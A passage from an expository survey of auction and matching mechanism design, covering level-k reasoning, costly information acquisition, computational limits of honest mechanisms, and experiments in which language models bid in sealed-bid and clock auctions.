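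In the standard equilibrium, each side shades its offer, and they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Level-1 traders shade more because they expect a random offer from the other side rather than a shaded one, so two of them trade only if the gap is at least 1/2. Level-2 traders overestimate how much the other side will shade, so they shade too little, and two of them trade whenever the gap is at least 1/6.

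| Traders | Gap in values needed for a trade | Chance of a trade | Average gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two level-1 traders | 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.083 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 28.1% | 0.141 |
| Two level-2 traders | 1/6 | 34.7% | 0.154 |

The first and last gains can be calculated from the gaps. Crawford gives 1/24 for the first, but that is too low. Trade happens one time in eight and creates a gain of at least 1/2 each time, so the average gain must be at least 1/16.

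The corresponding direct mechanism asks both traders for their values and applies the equilibrium result. A level-1 trader expects the other to report a random number between 0 and 1. Honest reports happen to have the same distribution, so the level-1 trader reports honestly, and so does a level-2 trader. Both types therefore get the equilibrium result. This is better than what level-1 traders get in the double auction but worse than what level-2 traders get there, so the format a designer should choose depends on which type is trading.

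In *Level-k mechanism design*, De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016, journal version 2019) prove a level-k revelation principle. They consider mechanisms that carry out one choice rule whatever the participants' levels, as long as nobody is at level 0. A level-2 participant believes that the others are at level 1. She expects her own strategy to produce the result that the rule prescribes for her true information, and the strategy she would use with different information to produce the result prescribed for that information. Since she prefers her own strategy, the rule must satisfy the ordinary incentive condition that honesty is a best response to honesty. A direct mechanism can then carry out the rule, at least among people who start out by expecting honest reports.

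The two results do not conflict, because the double auction doesn't carry out a single rule. Whether a trade happens depends on the traders' levels as well as their values. The same is true of Format A, where a level-2 bidder with a value of 0.6, who expects bids of $v/2$, bids 0.40 and beats a level-1 bidder with a value of 0.7, who bids 0.35. If a designer insists on an outcome that does not depend on people's levels, de Clippel and colleagues' principle applies and leaves her with roughly the usual options. If she cares about average outcomes and accepts that they vary with levels, she may do better with a format that gives people a reason to shade their reports.

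*Mechanism design with level k types* (Kneeland, 2017) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that fully efficient trade is always possible with level-k traders. In equilibrium, no mechanism can guarantee it. One likely reason for the difference is that efficiency only determines who ends up with the object, so the price can vary with the traders' levels.

A designer could also abuse people's naive expectations. In an auction that Crawford and colleagues invented, a bidder who bids exactly 1 gets the object free, unless her rival also bids 1. If both bid 1, one of them is chosen at random to win and pays a large sum $M$. A level-1 bidder assumes that her rival bids at random and will almost never bid exactly 1, so she bids 1. If both bidders reason this way, the seller collects $M$, however large it is. This assumes that people would reason the same way when the sum was enormous, which is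 hard to believe. The example is a warning against optimising a mechanism for one particular model of error.

When the designer does not know traders' levels and the mechanism must make honesty optimal for every level, Crawford finds that the best direct mechanism is usually a posted price. The designer names a price, and the two trade if both accept. Each trader has a dominant strategy, so their expectations do not matter. But if either rejects the price, they don't trade, even if they could have agreed on another one.

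### Mechanisms that need only one guess

In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li (2018) look for mechanisms between a posted price and a double auction. They call a mechanism strategically simple if each participant can find her best strategy using only her belief about what the others want and her certainty that they will not play dominated strategies. She does not need to consider what they believe about her.

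Their main example replaces the posted price with a price cap. Suppose the cap is 12 dollars, the seller values the object at 2, and she thinks the buyer's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. She expects to earn the most by lowering the price to $(20+2)/2 = 11$ dollars. A buyer who values the object at 11.50 then buys it, though he would have refused a posted price of 12. A seller who values it at 10 would like to ask 15, so she asks the full 12. The buyer only has to compare the price with his value, and the seller only has to guess that value.

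The double auction is not strategically simple. The seller wants to ask for just less than the buyer is offering, so she has to guess his offer. His offer depends on his guess about her ask, which depends on his guess about her guess, and so on. The first-price auction has the same regress. With a price cap, a level-2 seller already sets the best price given her beliefs about the buyer's value, whereas in the double auction, offers get closer to the equilibrium at higher levels but never reach it.

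Börgers and Li show that, in trade between one buyer and one seller, the strategically simple mechanisms are exactly those in which one side proposes terms and the other accepts or refuses. Voting allows many more such mechanisms. For example, one committee member could choose two candidates from a longer list, and the others could then decide between them by majority vote, so only the first member has to guess what anyone else wants.

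Strategic simplicity and Li's obvious strategy-proofness address different difficulties. Any mechanism with a dominant strategy is strategically simple, including the sealed second-price auction, which people play badly. Börgers and Li also define strategic simplicity on a table of strategies with duplicates removed. The criterion therefore classifies a Dutch auction and a first-price sealed-bid auction the same way, so it cannot explain why people play them differently.

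### Models in which the tree matters

Some models predict different behavior in games with the same payoff table. In McKelvey and Palfrey's agent quantal response equilibrium, players usually pick better actions but sometimes err, and they err separately at each decision. Suppose three options are equally good. A player who chooses among them once takes each a third of the time. If she first decides whether to take option 1, and chooses between the other two only if she declines, she takes option 1 half the time.

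Lin and Palfrey's dynamic cognitive hierarchy model adds learning about how sophisticated the other players are. If a naive player stops a Dutch clock at random, each price that passes without a bid is evidence that the rival is not naive. In the model, a bidder can adjust to this evidence as the price falls, but she has no such opportunity in a sealed-bid auction.

Sequential cursed equilibrium, from Cohen and Li, describes players who draw conclusions from events they observe but neglect what they could infer from hypothetical ones. It matters most when rivals have information about the object's value, such as how much oil lies under a tract of land. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction may forget that winning would mean her rivals were less optimistic, while a bidder in a Dutch auction has seen that no rival bought at a higher price. Where bidders know exactly what the object is worth to them,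 as in the experiments of Cox and colleagues and of Katok and Kwasnica, they learn nothing about its value from a rival's decision not to buy.

None of the three models includes the time between decisions. The Harvard clocks all fell by the same 5 tokens per tick, so these models predict the same bids at every speed. Only a model with a cost or pleasure of waiting explains why the price rose as the clock slowed.

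## What changes when thinking is costly?

A table of payoffs leaves out the time spent waiting, and it also leaves out the effort of working out what an object is worth. A company bidding for a competitor has to study that competitor's accounts, and a bus operator bidding for a route has to estimate the cost of running it. When bidders have to put in effort to learn their values, the format changes what they should do, even if they make no mistakes.

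### Paying to learn a value

Suppose an object is worth either 0 or 100 dollars to a bidder, with equal probability, and she can pay 10 dollars to learn which. Her only rival values it at either 10 or 60 dollars, also with equal probability, and bids his true value.

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, she has to decide in advance whether to pay the 10-dollar fee to learn her value. If she doesn't, her best bid is her average value of 50 dollars. She then wins only when the rival bids 10, which happens half the time, and gains 40 on average when she wins, so her expected gain is 20 dollars. If she pays, she bids 100 or 0, depending on what she learns. Half the time the object is worth 100, and she gets it for 10 or 60 dollars, gaining 65 on average. Her expected gain is 32.50 dollars, or 22.50 after the fee, so she should pay.

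In a clock auction, she can wait to see whether the rival leaves at 10 dollars before she pays the fee. If he does, she wins without paying it and gains 40 on average. If the price passes 10, she knows that his value is 60, and she pays the fee. Half the time she then learns that the object is worth 100 and wins it for 60, so she gains 20 on average, or 10 after the fee. Her expected gain from the whole plan is 25 dollars.

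The clock is better for her because the worth of the information depends on the rival's value. If his value is 10, the information is worth only 5 dollars, since it can only save her from paying 10 dollars for something worthless. If his value is 60, it is worth 20, because without it she would never win. The sealed bidder pays for information worth 12.50 on average, while the clock bidder buys it only when it is worth 20. If the information were free, both formats would give her 32.50.

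The size of the fee determines how the two formats compare.

| Fee for learning her value | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $5 | Pays | Pays at the start |
| $5 to $12.50 | Pays | Pays only if the price passes 10 |
| $12.50 to $20 | Doesn't pay | Pays only if the price passes 10 |
| More than $20 | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

The formats are equivalent for the bidder when information is very cheap or very expensive. In between, a clock auction may lead her to buy information less often than a sealed-bid auction would, or more often, as in the earlier example of the expert and the painting.

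With a fee of 10 dollars, the seller also prefers the clock, because the average price is 22.50 dollars, compared with 17.50 in the sealed auction. The difference comes from cases where the object is worthless to the bidder. In the sealed auction she knows this and bids nothing, but in the clock auction she finds out only after staying in until the price reaches 10 dollars.

The fee also weakens Vickrey's argument. Once the bidder has decided how much to learn, bidding her best estimate is still dominant. But to decide whether to pay to learn, she has to guess what her rival will bid, as she would in a first-price auction.

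### Auctions with many bidders

*Auctions and Information Acquisition* (Compte and Jehiel 2005, published in a journal in 2007) studies auctions with any number of bidders, where some know their values and the others can pay to learn them. In a sealed second-price auction with enough bidders, nobody pays, because anyone who did would probably lose anyway. In a clock auction that shows when rivals drop out, some bidders pay with positive probability however many there are, because there is always a chance that all but one rival will drop out early.

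In one of their examples, scaled up to dollars, a bidder can pay a fee of 2.50 to learn her value. Her five rivals already know theirs, and each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If the price turns out to be $p$, an informed bidder gains $(100-p)^2/200$ on average, before the fee. In a sealed auction, the price she faces is the highest of her rivals' five values, so her average gain is 2.38 dollars, less than the fee. But suppose that in a clock auction four rivals have dropped out by the time the price reaches 50. The last rival's value is now equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 100, so learning her own value is worth 4.17 dollars and she should pay.

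This possibility also gives her a reason to stay in the auction longer. In the example, her average value is 50 dollars, but she stays until the price reaches at least 55 dollars without paying the fee. If only one rival remains by then, she can pay to learn her value, and if several remain, she can leave without paying anything. With many such bidders, this waiting alone raises the seller's revenue by at least 2.8 percent. Someone who compared her exit price with her best estimate of her value would conclude that she had overbid.

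Learning can also hurt the seller. If there are few bidders, one of them may learn that the object is worth little to her and leave sooner than she otherwise would. This is why the clock earns more only when there are enough bidders, as Compte and Jehiel prove.

Their result also depends on bidders seeing when rivals drop out. When there are so many rivals that learning one's value is not worthwhile in a sealed auction, a clock auction that hides exits also has an equilibrium in which nobody learns. A bidder can infer from the rising price only that her strongest rival would pay at least that much. Seeing rivals leave also helped in the Berlin auctions, but those bidders already knew their values, so it must have helped for another reason.

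Compte and Jehiel think the same reasoning may explain why sellers of complex assets often hold several rounds. For example, a seller can take sealed bids, invite the two highest bidders to a second round and give them time to investigate the asset in between. Bidders who reach the second round know they have a good chance of winning, so the investigation is more likely to be worth the expense.

### How much does a bidder need to know?

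A bidder often doesn't need to know her exact value. *Auction design with costly preference elicitation* (Parkes, 2005) gives an example with three bidders who value an item at $4, $8 and $12. The second knows her exact value, but the first knows only that his is between $2 and $7, and the third only that hers is between $11 and $15. In an open auction where anyone can raise the bid, the second and third push the price to just above $8, and the third wins. The first and third never have to work out their exact values, but they would have to in order to bid honestly in a sealed auction.

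Parkes therefore proposes that two mechanisms should count as equivalent only if they produce the same outcome and require participants to reveal the same information. Under this definition, the open auction and the sealed auction are not equivalent. A version of the revelation principle still holds, but the mechanism that replaces all others collects information in stages, and only as needed. For example, a bidder might have to reveal whether her value is at least 8 dollars, but not her exact value.

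A mechanism can be limited to questions worth answering only if its designer has information about how much effort each answer would take the participant. Parkes assumes that participants can report this information without effort. He finds this more believable than the usual assumption that they can report their values without effort, since a bus operator can probably describe how she would estimate the cost of a route more easily than she can estimate it for thousands of routes.

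He compared a sealed auction, a fixed posted price and an ascending auction in computer simulations. Bidders at first knew only that their values lay between 0 and 10, and each question they answered narrowed that range at a cost of either 0.05 or 0.50. The sealed auction did well with few bidders. But when questions cost 0.50, it broke down with ten or more bidders, because the winner could no longer expect to recover the cost of even one question. With many bidders, the posted price allocated the item better than the sealed auction. The ascending auction matched the sealed auction in small groups and did at least as well as the posted price in large ones.

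These results reverse the usual ranking of sealed bids and posted prices, since a sealed second-price auction always gives the item to the bidder who values it most if everyone knows their value. But Parkes had the simulated bidders follow rules of thumb because the equilibrium was too hard to calculate. For example, a bidder in the ascending auction decided whether to answer a question as if the current price were final.

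### Investigating the competition

In the sealed auction with the 10-dollar fee, suppose the bidder could also pay 2 dollars to learn her rival's value. She would then pay the 10-dollar fee only if his value was 60, just as she does on the clock. This plan would be worth 23 dollars (25 minus the 2 she spent), compared with 22.50 if she learned only her own value. She would be paying for information that a clock bidder gets from the price.

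Larson and Sandholm call this strategic deliberation. They describe two delivery companies bidding for an extra job. To find out what the job would cost, a company may have to solve two difficult route-planning problems, one with the job and one without it. If the rival's cost is easier to estimate, a company might estimate that first and skip its own calculation if the rival looks certain to win. Pernoud and Gleyze (2023), in *How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions*, describe a similar incentive in company takeovers, where buyers want to pay for a thorough investigation only if they have a fair chance of winning.

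Honest bidding does not remove this incentive, and a clock auction does not always remove it either. Suppose the rival's value could also be 95. When the price passes 10, the bidder knows only that the rival's value is 60 or 95. Learning her own value is worth 20 dollars to her if the rival's value is 60, but only 2.50 if it is 95. She would therefore pay a small amount to find out the rival's value before spending 10 dollars to learn her own.

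Larson and Sandholm prove that some of this is unavoidable. They consider mechanisms that ask participants only about their values and whose results depend on the answers. They would also like such a mechanism to do three things:

- leave the calculations to the participants
- give nobody a reason to investigate a rival's value
- give nobody a reason to mislead the others about her own value

No such mechanism does all three for every possible set of problems and costs, but a particular auction may still do all three for the people who take part in it. One suggested way around the theorem is to pay participants who can calculate cheaply to do so for everyone.

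### When an honest mechanism is too hard to run

The revelation principle guarantees that an honest direct mechanism exists but, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), not that it is simple, fast or computable. Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* that a designer can do better with a mechanism that gives participants a reason to lie.

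In a simplified version of their idea, an employer with 100 workers gives Ann's project either the usual team or a special team of ten. If Ann needs ten particular people, the employer should give them to her. Alternatively, she may only have a list of which workers quarrel with each other. She then slightly prefers any special team without a quarrel to the usual one, but a special team hurts Ben's project more than it helps her.

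| Why Ann wants a special team | Total benefit to Ann and Ben with the usual team | Total benefit with the special team |
|---|---|---|
| She needs ten particular people | 0 + 2 = 2 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| She wants to avoid quarrels | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The employer can't charge for teams or check Ann's reasons, and she needs particular people often enough that he doesn't want to abolish special teams. If he wants her to be honest, he has to find her a quarrel-free team whenever the list she hands in allows one. Otherwise she could find one herself and pretend to need those ten people. There are about 17 trillion possible teams, and the search is an NP-complete problem, a kind that computer scientists expect to take impractically long in the worst cases.

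The employer could instead give a special team to anyone who names one and the usual team to anyone who hands in a list. Ann then has a reason to lie, but she has to do the search herself. If she finds a quarrel-free team, she names it, and the result is the same as under the honest rule. If she doesn't, she gets the usual team, which is better for the two projects together. The employer does less work, and the result is never worse and sometimes better.

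*Mechanism design for software agents with complete information* appears to contradict this, because it shows that the revelation principle holds when the mechanism and the participants are both limited to calculations that finish in a reasonable time. The principle fails when only the mechanism has this limit. The two results are compatible because a lie that would help Ann can exist without her being able to find it. If she can't find a quarrel-free team, the best she can do is hand in her list, so the employer's easy rule already gives her no reason to lie.

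A designer who relies on manipulation being hard to compute is assuming that participants can't find a profitable lie. But a search that is hard in the worst case may be easy in most cases, and better software makes it easier. *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation* (Conitzer, 2006) shows that, under fairly mild conditions, no voting rule is usually hard to manipulate.

The burden can also fall on ordinary participants, as in the game from Halpern and Pass in which reporting a long string of bits takes more communication than the players can spare. In their general model, each player chooses a computer program, and her payoff depends on what the program does and how much computing it uses. Such games may have no equilibrium.

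Their example is rock-paper-scissors with a small penalty for choosing at random. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice and avoids the penalty, so neither player will randomise. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them can do better by switching. A designer who accounts for the cost of thinking may therefore have no equilibrium to use in predicting what people will do.

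### Approximate Vickrey auctions

Vickrey's auction has a general version for selling many things at once, known as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. Participants report what each possible outcome is worth to them, the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total value, and each participant pays for the loss that her presence causes the others. Let $k$ be the chosen outcome, $v_i$ participant $i$'s true values and $w_j$ the values that the others report. Her payoff is then

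$$v_i(k) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j(k) + h_i,$$

where $h_i$ does not depend on her report. Apart from $h_i$, her payoff is the total value to everyone, so she wants the mechanism to choose the outcome that maximises this total. An honest report allows it to do so.

When bidders can bid on combinations of objects, finding the best outcome may take too long, so a designer might switch to a quick approximate method but keep the payment formula. Suppose Ann bids 10 dollars for A and B together, Ben bids 9 for A, and Cleo bids 9 for B. A quick method that accepts the highest bid first gives both objects to Ann, although Ben and Cleo value them at 18 in total. If Ben overstates his value as 11, the method accepts his bid first, then Cleo's. The others now get 9 dollars of value instead of the 10 they would get without him, so he pays the 1 dollar difference and gains 8.

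Ben's lie corrects the method's mistake, but if Cleo bids only 50 cents, the same lie makes him pay 9.50 for object A, which is more than it is worth to him. His best report depends on hers, so he no longer has a dominant strategy.

*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) proves that almost every shortcut has this problem. Suppose a VCG auction for combinations of objects does not always find the best allocation. If honesty is still a dominant strategy, the auction must sometimes withhold an object from the only person who wants it.

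Their remedy lets participants help the algorithm without lying. In the "second chance" mechanism, each participant reports her values and may also submit an appeal, an alternative set of inputs for the algorithm to try. The mechanism judges every result by the reported values and keeps the best one. Ben would honestly report 9 and appeal for a trial run with his bid at 11. If Cleo bids 9, the trial produces 18 dollars of value instead of 10, so he gets the object. If she bids 50 cents, the trial produces 9.50, and the mechanism keeps the original allocation.

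This guarantee is weaker than that of a dominant strategy. A better report might exist that Ben hasn't thought of, but if he knows of a lie that might help, he does better to submit it as an appeal. Nisan and Ronen regard this as a strong reason for honesty. The guarantee seems to suit people who can't search every possibility, although they have to understand what an appeal is for.

### Boundedly rational, or rational with a cost?

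In the clock auction, the bidder who pays 10 dollars for an object that turns out to be worthless followed the best plan available and was unlucky. An experimenter who knew her value but ignored the fee would wrongly count the purchase as an error.

Parkes gives a similar example with a posted price of 5 dollars. Each question a buyer asks herself costs 5 cents and halves the range of her possible values. If she knows only that her value is between 4 and 7 dollars, she should buy without asking any, because more information is unlikely to change her mind. If the range is 3 to 8, she should think first. Buying an item worth 4.20 for 5 dollars could therefore be rational for someone who started with the narrower range.

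Working out how much to think also takes thought, so counting the cost of thinking may not make all the errors described so far rational. Halpern and Pass assume that players know what every program costs and can pick the best one without effort. They consider this appropriate for people with enough experience, which a first-time bidder lacks. Even with a computer, Parkes could not find the equilibrium plan for buying information in an ascending auction.

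The model also has to specify when the player chooses her program. In the guessing game about prime numbers, passing is the best choice when the number is long. But for any particular prime, a program that simply prints "prime" is correct and takes almost no computation, so it would be the best choice if she could pick her program after seeing the number. Halpern and Pass therefore have her choose before she sees it. If she chose afterwards, the model would have to represent her uncertainty about whether the number is prime in some other way.

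Rational economising is a poor explanation of the results in Li's prize game, where higher stakes did not narrow the gap between formats. It is more plausible when the cost is a visible fee, an accountant's bill or a week of calculation. An experimenter could test it by charging for information in the example with values of 0 and 100. With a 15-dollar fee, a rational bidder would never buy the information in the sealed auction, and would buy it in the clock auction only once the price had passed 10 dollars. With a 10-dollar fee, she would also buy it in the sealed auction. A bidder who bought the information at the start of every clock auction would be making a mistake that its cost could not explain.

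## Do language models respond to format as people do?

Most of the bidders discussed so far have been people, but language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can also bid. An experimenter can describe an auction to a model, give it a value and ask for a bid, then keep the mechanism fixed while changing the agent, which is hard to do with people. The gap between sealed-bid and clock auctions should appear with any agent if it comes from the rules alone, but should shrink as agents improve if it comes from their limits.

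### One pricing rule in two formats

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, gave the second-price rule to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. These older or smaller models were well behind the best available when the paper came out in September 2026. Zhu and colleagues chose models that could follow the task but still made mistakes.

Three simulated bidders competed in each auction, with independent values between 0 and 49 dollars. In the sealed format, each bidder wrote a short plan and then a bid. In the clock format, the price rose by 50 cents at a time, and each bidder chose at every price whether to stay, without learning when the others left.

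| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bid | Average bid minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

All four models underbid on average, whereas practised human bidders mostly overbid. The clock moved every model's average error closer to zero and eliminated most of the sealed-bid errors of 10 to 20 dollars. Practice and seeing other bidders drop out cannot explain the gain, because the models had neither. The experiment does not show whether the gain came from the rising price or from the separate decision at each step.

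Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed bid and changed only the text around it.

| Change to the sealed-bid instructions | Average distance from value before | Average distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Lay out both cases: win and pay the second-highest bid, or lose and pay nothing | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| State that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| Ask for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
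| Use a menu description | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Ask what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |

Both helpful texts state that the bid does not set the price. The menu description implies this but leaves the reader to infer it, and it helped the models no more than it had helped people. Asking for worst cases prompts part of the comparison in Li's definition, but the model still has to carry it out. Thinking about rivals is unnecessary when there is a dominant strategy, and the prompt to do so made all four models perform worse.

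The two improvements are less certain than they look. Each is statistically significant on its own but narrowly misses the usual threshold after a correction for all twenty prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried. Four models are also a small sample.

### Better bids without better reasons

The written plans improved much less than the bids. None of the 600 plans written after the statement about winning and paying repeated its point, and correct descriptions of the payment rule became no more common. The worst-case prompt raised mentions of worst cases from 2 to 43 percent of plans but barely changed the bids. A short plan need not reveal how a model arrived at its bid, so the models' reasoning may have changed even where their plans did not. These results show that a designer has to check the bids as well as the plans.

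When GPT-4o's plan named an amount, its bid almost always matched it. The most common plan was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid. But GPT-4o planned to do this in 66 percent of first-price auctions, 68 percent of second-price auctions and 60 percent of third-price auctions. Kagel and Levin's students at least adjusted their bids in the right direction for each rule, while GPT-4o planned in much the same way under all three.

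In the clock auction, a model's ability to explain what it was doing made little difference. Claude's exits were on average 27 cents from its value when its plan included the rule for when to leave, and 43 cents when it did not.

### A matching score of zero

Zhu and colleagues also tested deferred acceptance with four students and four schools. They chose school priorities without cycles so that they could use the obviously strategy-proof format. In this format, a program asks one student at a time whether a particular school is her favourite among those left, and assigns it to her immediately if she answers yes. They know of no earlier experiment with this format, on people or on models.

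For ranked lists, error was the share of pairs of schools in the wrong order, out of six pairs in a list of four schools. The average error ranged from 1 percent for GPT-4o to 8 percent for Gemini. In the sequential format, all four models had zero error.

The models may have made mistakes despite that score of zero. If a student accepts W although she prefers Y, her record contains only one school, so there is no pair in the wrong order to count as an error. A student who turns down her favourite and picks it when the program offers it again also scores zero.

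Zhu and colleagues checked each answer. Claude got 16 of 194 decisions wrong (8.2 percent), Gemma got 3 of 210 wrong, and Gemini and GPT-4o made no mistakes. In 13 of its 16 errors, Claude turned down its favourite school, although the prompt listed its preferences in order. These rates cannot be compared with the error rates on lists, which count pairs rather than answers, so the data do not show how much the sequential format helped.

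The wording of the instructions clearly affected the ranked lists, where the measure stayed the same. The average error was 4.2 percent with the standard description, 0.2 percent with an added statement that a rejection only redirects an application, and 7.8 percent with an instruction to think one step ahead.

### Comparing models with people

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, revised September 2026) asked in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* whether the formats that are hard for people are also hard for models. Published auction studies rarely include individual bids, so the researchers reconstructed them. For each study, they assumed that some people bid close to the theoretical benchmark, some above it and some below it, fitted the proportions to the published results, and then simulated bids. The human figures are therefore estimates with a margin of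 error.

Their measure divides the average error by the average benchmark bid:

$$\Delta = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{average of } |b - b^*|}{\text{average of } b^*}$$

Here $b$ is a bid and $b^*$ is the benchmark, which is the equilibrium bid in a first-price auction and the bidder's value in a second-price or clock auction. The table gives $\Delta$ in percent for auctions in which bidders knew their own values, leaving out results based on fewer than 30 bids.

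| Format | People (estimated) | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price sealed bid | 24.8 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 | 0.1 |
| Second-price sealed bid, affiliated values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 53.1 | 1.4 |
| Second-price sealed bid, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 54.9 | 0.2 |
| Clock, exits hidden | 5.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | – | – | – |
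| Clock, exits shown | 3.5 | 0.8 | – | 5.7 | – | – |

The order of difficulty was the same as for people in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, the three larger models that do not reason at length before answering. All three made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, and still smaller errors in clock auctions where there were enough bids to compare. Llama, the smallest model, made larger errors in second-price than in first-price auctions. GPT-5-mini, which does reason at length, made too few errors to rank the formats by difficulty.

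For GPT-4o, eight of the ten pairs of formats had the same order as in people. That is suggestive, but a random ranking of five formats would agree at least this well about 12 percent of the time.

The first-price comparison is also weaker evidence. Suppose a bidder always bids 85 percent of her value. With three bidders, the first-price equilibrium bid is 67 percent of value, so she overbids by about 28 percent. In a second-price auction, where the benchmark is her value, she underbids by 15 percent. A single fixed habit, much like GPT-4o's, is therefore enough to make the first-price auction look harder. The comparison between clock and sealed bid does not have this problem, because the benchmark is the bidder's value in both.

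The models' errors did not match people's in size or direction. No model's figures fell within the estimated human range in more than two of the five formats. With independent values, about 92 percent of people's mistaken second-price bids were too high, while 81 percent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low. Claude was the only model whose mistaken bids were mostly too high, as people's were.

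Some of this mismatch may come from differences in practice, since each model bid once, while the human figures come from people who had bid repeatedly. In the first round in Berlin, people also bid far below their values. But Shah and colleagues found that models did not learn meaningfully when shown the results of earlier auctions, so they did not pick up the human habit of overbidding.

Shah and colleagues also described the sealed bid to the models as the price at which a bidder would automatically leave a rising clock. The error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 percent for GPT-4o and from 8.1 to 7.1 percent for Claude, but rose from 5.0 to 9.3 percent for Gemini. They treat the two improvements as a match with the passive clock in Berlin, but the match is loose because people there improved only after watching the clock run.

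A last experiment varied the closing rule in simulated auctions like eBay's. GPT-4o bidders settled 19 of 30 auctions in the final scheduled period when the closing time was fixed, but only 2 of 30 when a late bid extended the auction. People also bid late more often on eBay, which had a fixed closing time, than in Amazon's early auctions, which did not.

### More capable models

The gap between formats mostly disappears with newer models, because they already bid well in the sealed auction. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report tests of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models' sealed bids were about 3 cents from value on average, so the helpful prompts could hardly improve them.

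In the study by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini produced no usable clock bids. It stated the dominant strategy at once instead of going through the prices one by one. In effect, it turned the clock auction into a sealed-bid auction, which the standard argument for strategic equivalence assumes any player can do.

Wording could still mislead a capable model. With the menu description, Claude Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to bids 8.70 dollars away from its value on average. In 145 plans, it solved the wrong auction, deriving the correct equilibrium for a first-price auction. The menu description is accurate but omits the phrase "second-highest bid", which the model may have relied on to recognise the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error also rose, from 12 cents to 2.24 dollars, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

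Newer models also rank less honestly under some strategy-proof matching procedures than under others. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) had GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash submit ranked lists as applicants. Under random serial dictatorship, at least 99 percent of lists were honest. Under deferred acceptance, about 95 percent were honest in the two markets with human data, compared with about 55 percent for people. Under top trading cycles, Gemini was honest only about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Students in Berlin also ranked more honestly under serial dictatorship than under top trading cycles.

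Models do not always follow the human order. Hoshino and colleagues also tested a variant of deferred acceptance that gets students better places by cancelling some priorities that only block others. Although the variant is not strategy-proof, people were more honest in it than in the standard procedure, at about 70 percent. The models were less honest in it than in the standard procedure, at 87 percent. They also became about 4 points less honest overall when the instructions described a job market instead of school or nursery places.

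### A limit of the agent or a property of the mechanism?

The sealed second-price auction fails Li's test regardless of who is bidding, but GPT-5 still bids truthfully in it, so failing the test does not by itself cause mistakes. The format determines what reasoning a bidder can skip, and the gap in performance between formats depends on whether she could have done that reasoning. The clock auction helped both students who overbid and models that underbid, which suggests it removes a difficulty that quite different agents share.

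The newer models may also do well because their training text contained the answer. Hoshino and colleagues saw models name mechanisms and dominant strategies that the instructions had not mentioned. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compared models before and after the training that adapts them for use as assistants, and found that this training brought play closer to equilibrium. In one-shot games with two choices per player, the models with this training matched human choices better in 57 of 71 comparisons. In games played over ten rounds, the models without it matched them better in 81 of 94. One proposed explanation is that one-shot games are textbook examples and are common in the text that models learn from.

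The story around a game can also change what a model does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested models on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating. Models that saw only the payoffs chose the equilibrium about 91 percent of the time, and they cooperated more when the game was set in a realistic scenario. For the more advanced models, including GPT-5.2, changing the order of presentation lowered coordination by only 3 to 6 points.

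Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also bid truthfully under the unfamiliar menu wording. But GPT-5 mini made large errors when the object was worth the same unknown amount to everyone and each bidder had only an estimate of that amount. Its $\Delta$ was 30 percent in first-price auctions of this kind and 15 percent in second-price ones. These auctions have no dominant strategy and, as in the oil example, winning is a sign that the bidder's estimate was too high.

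Testing models on an auction that no textbook covers would separate recall from reasoning. Li's plus-X auction did this for people. A researcher could invent a new strategy-proof rule and give it to the strongest current models in both sealed-bid and clock formats. If the gap between the formats reappeared, the newer models would have the same kind of limit as the older ones, but one that doesn't show in familiar auctions.

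## What does the simpler format cost?

A designer selling a single object gives up little by using a clock auction. It produces the same result as a sealed second-price auction, people play it better, and bidders may need less effort to learn their own values. The designer gives up more when there are several objects to sell or when money can't change hands. Some good rules for assigning school places have no obviously strategy-proof (OSP) format, and the same problem arises in voting.

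Bade and Gonczarowski (2016) show in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* that median voting has no OSP format. Suppose five people vote on a tax rate, and the first to act wants 8 percent. The result could be 2 if she votes for 8 and the other four all vote for 2, but it could be 8 if she votes for 7 and the others all vote for 8. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant, because its worst result is worse for her than the best result of lying.

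The OSP rules that remain give one voter a free choice within a central range and let others block her choices outside it. *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (2026) proves that when the options have uncertain consequences, dictatorships are the only rules that follow a unanimous vote and have an OSP format.

### Selling several things at once

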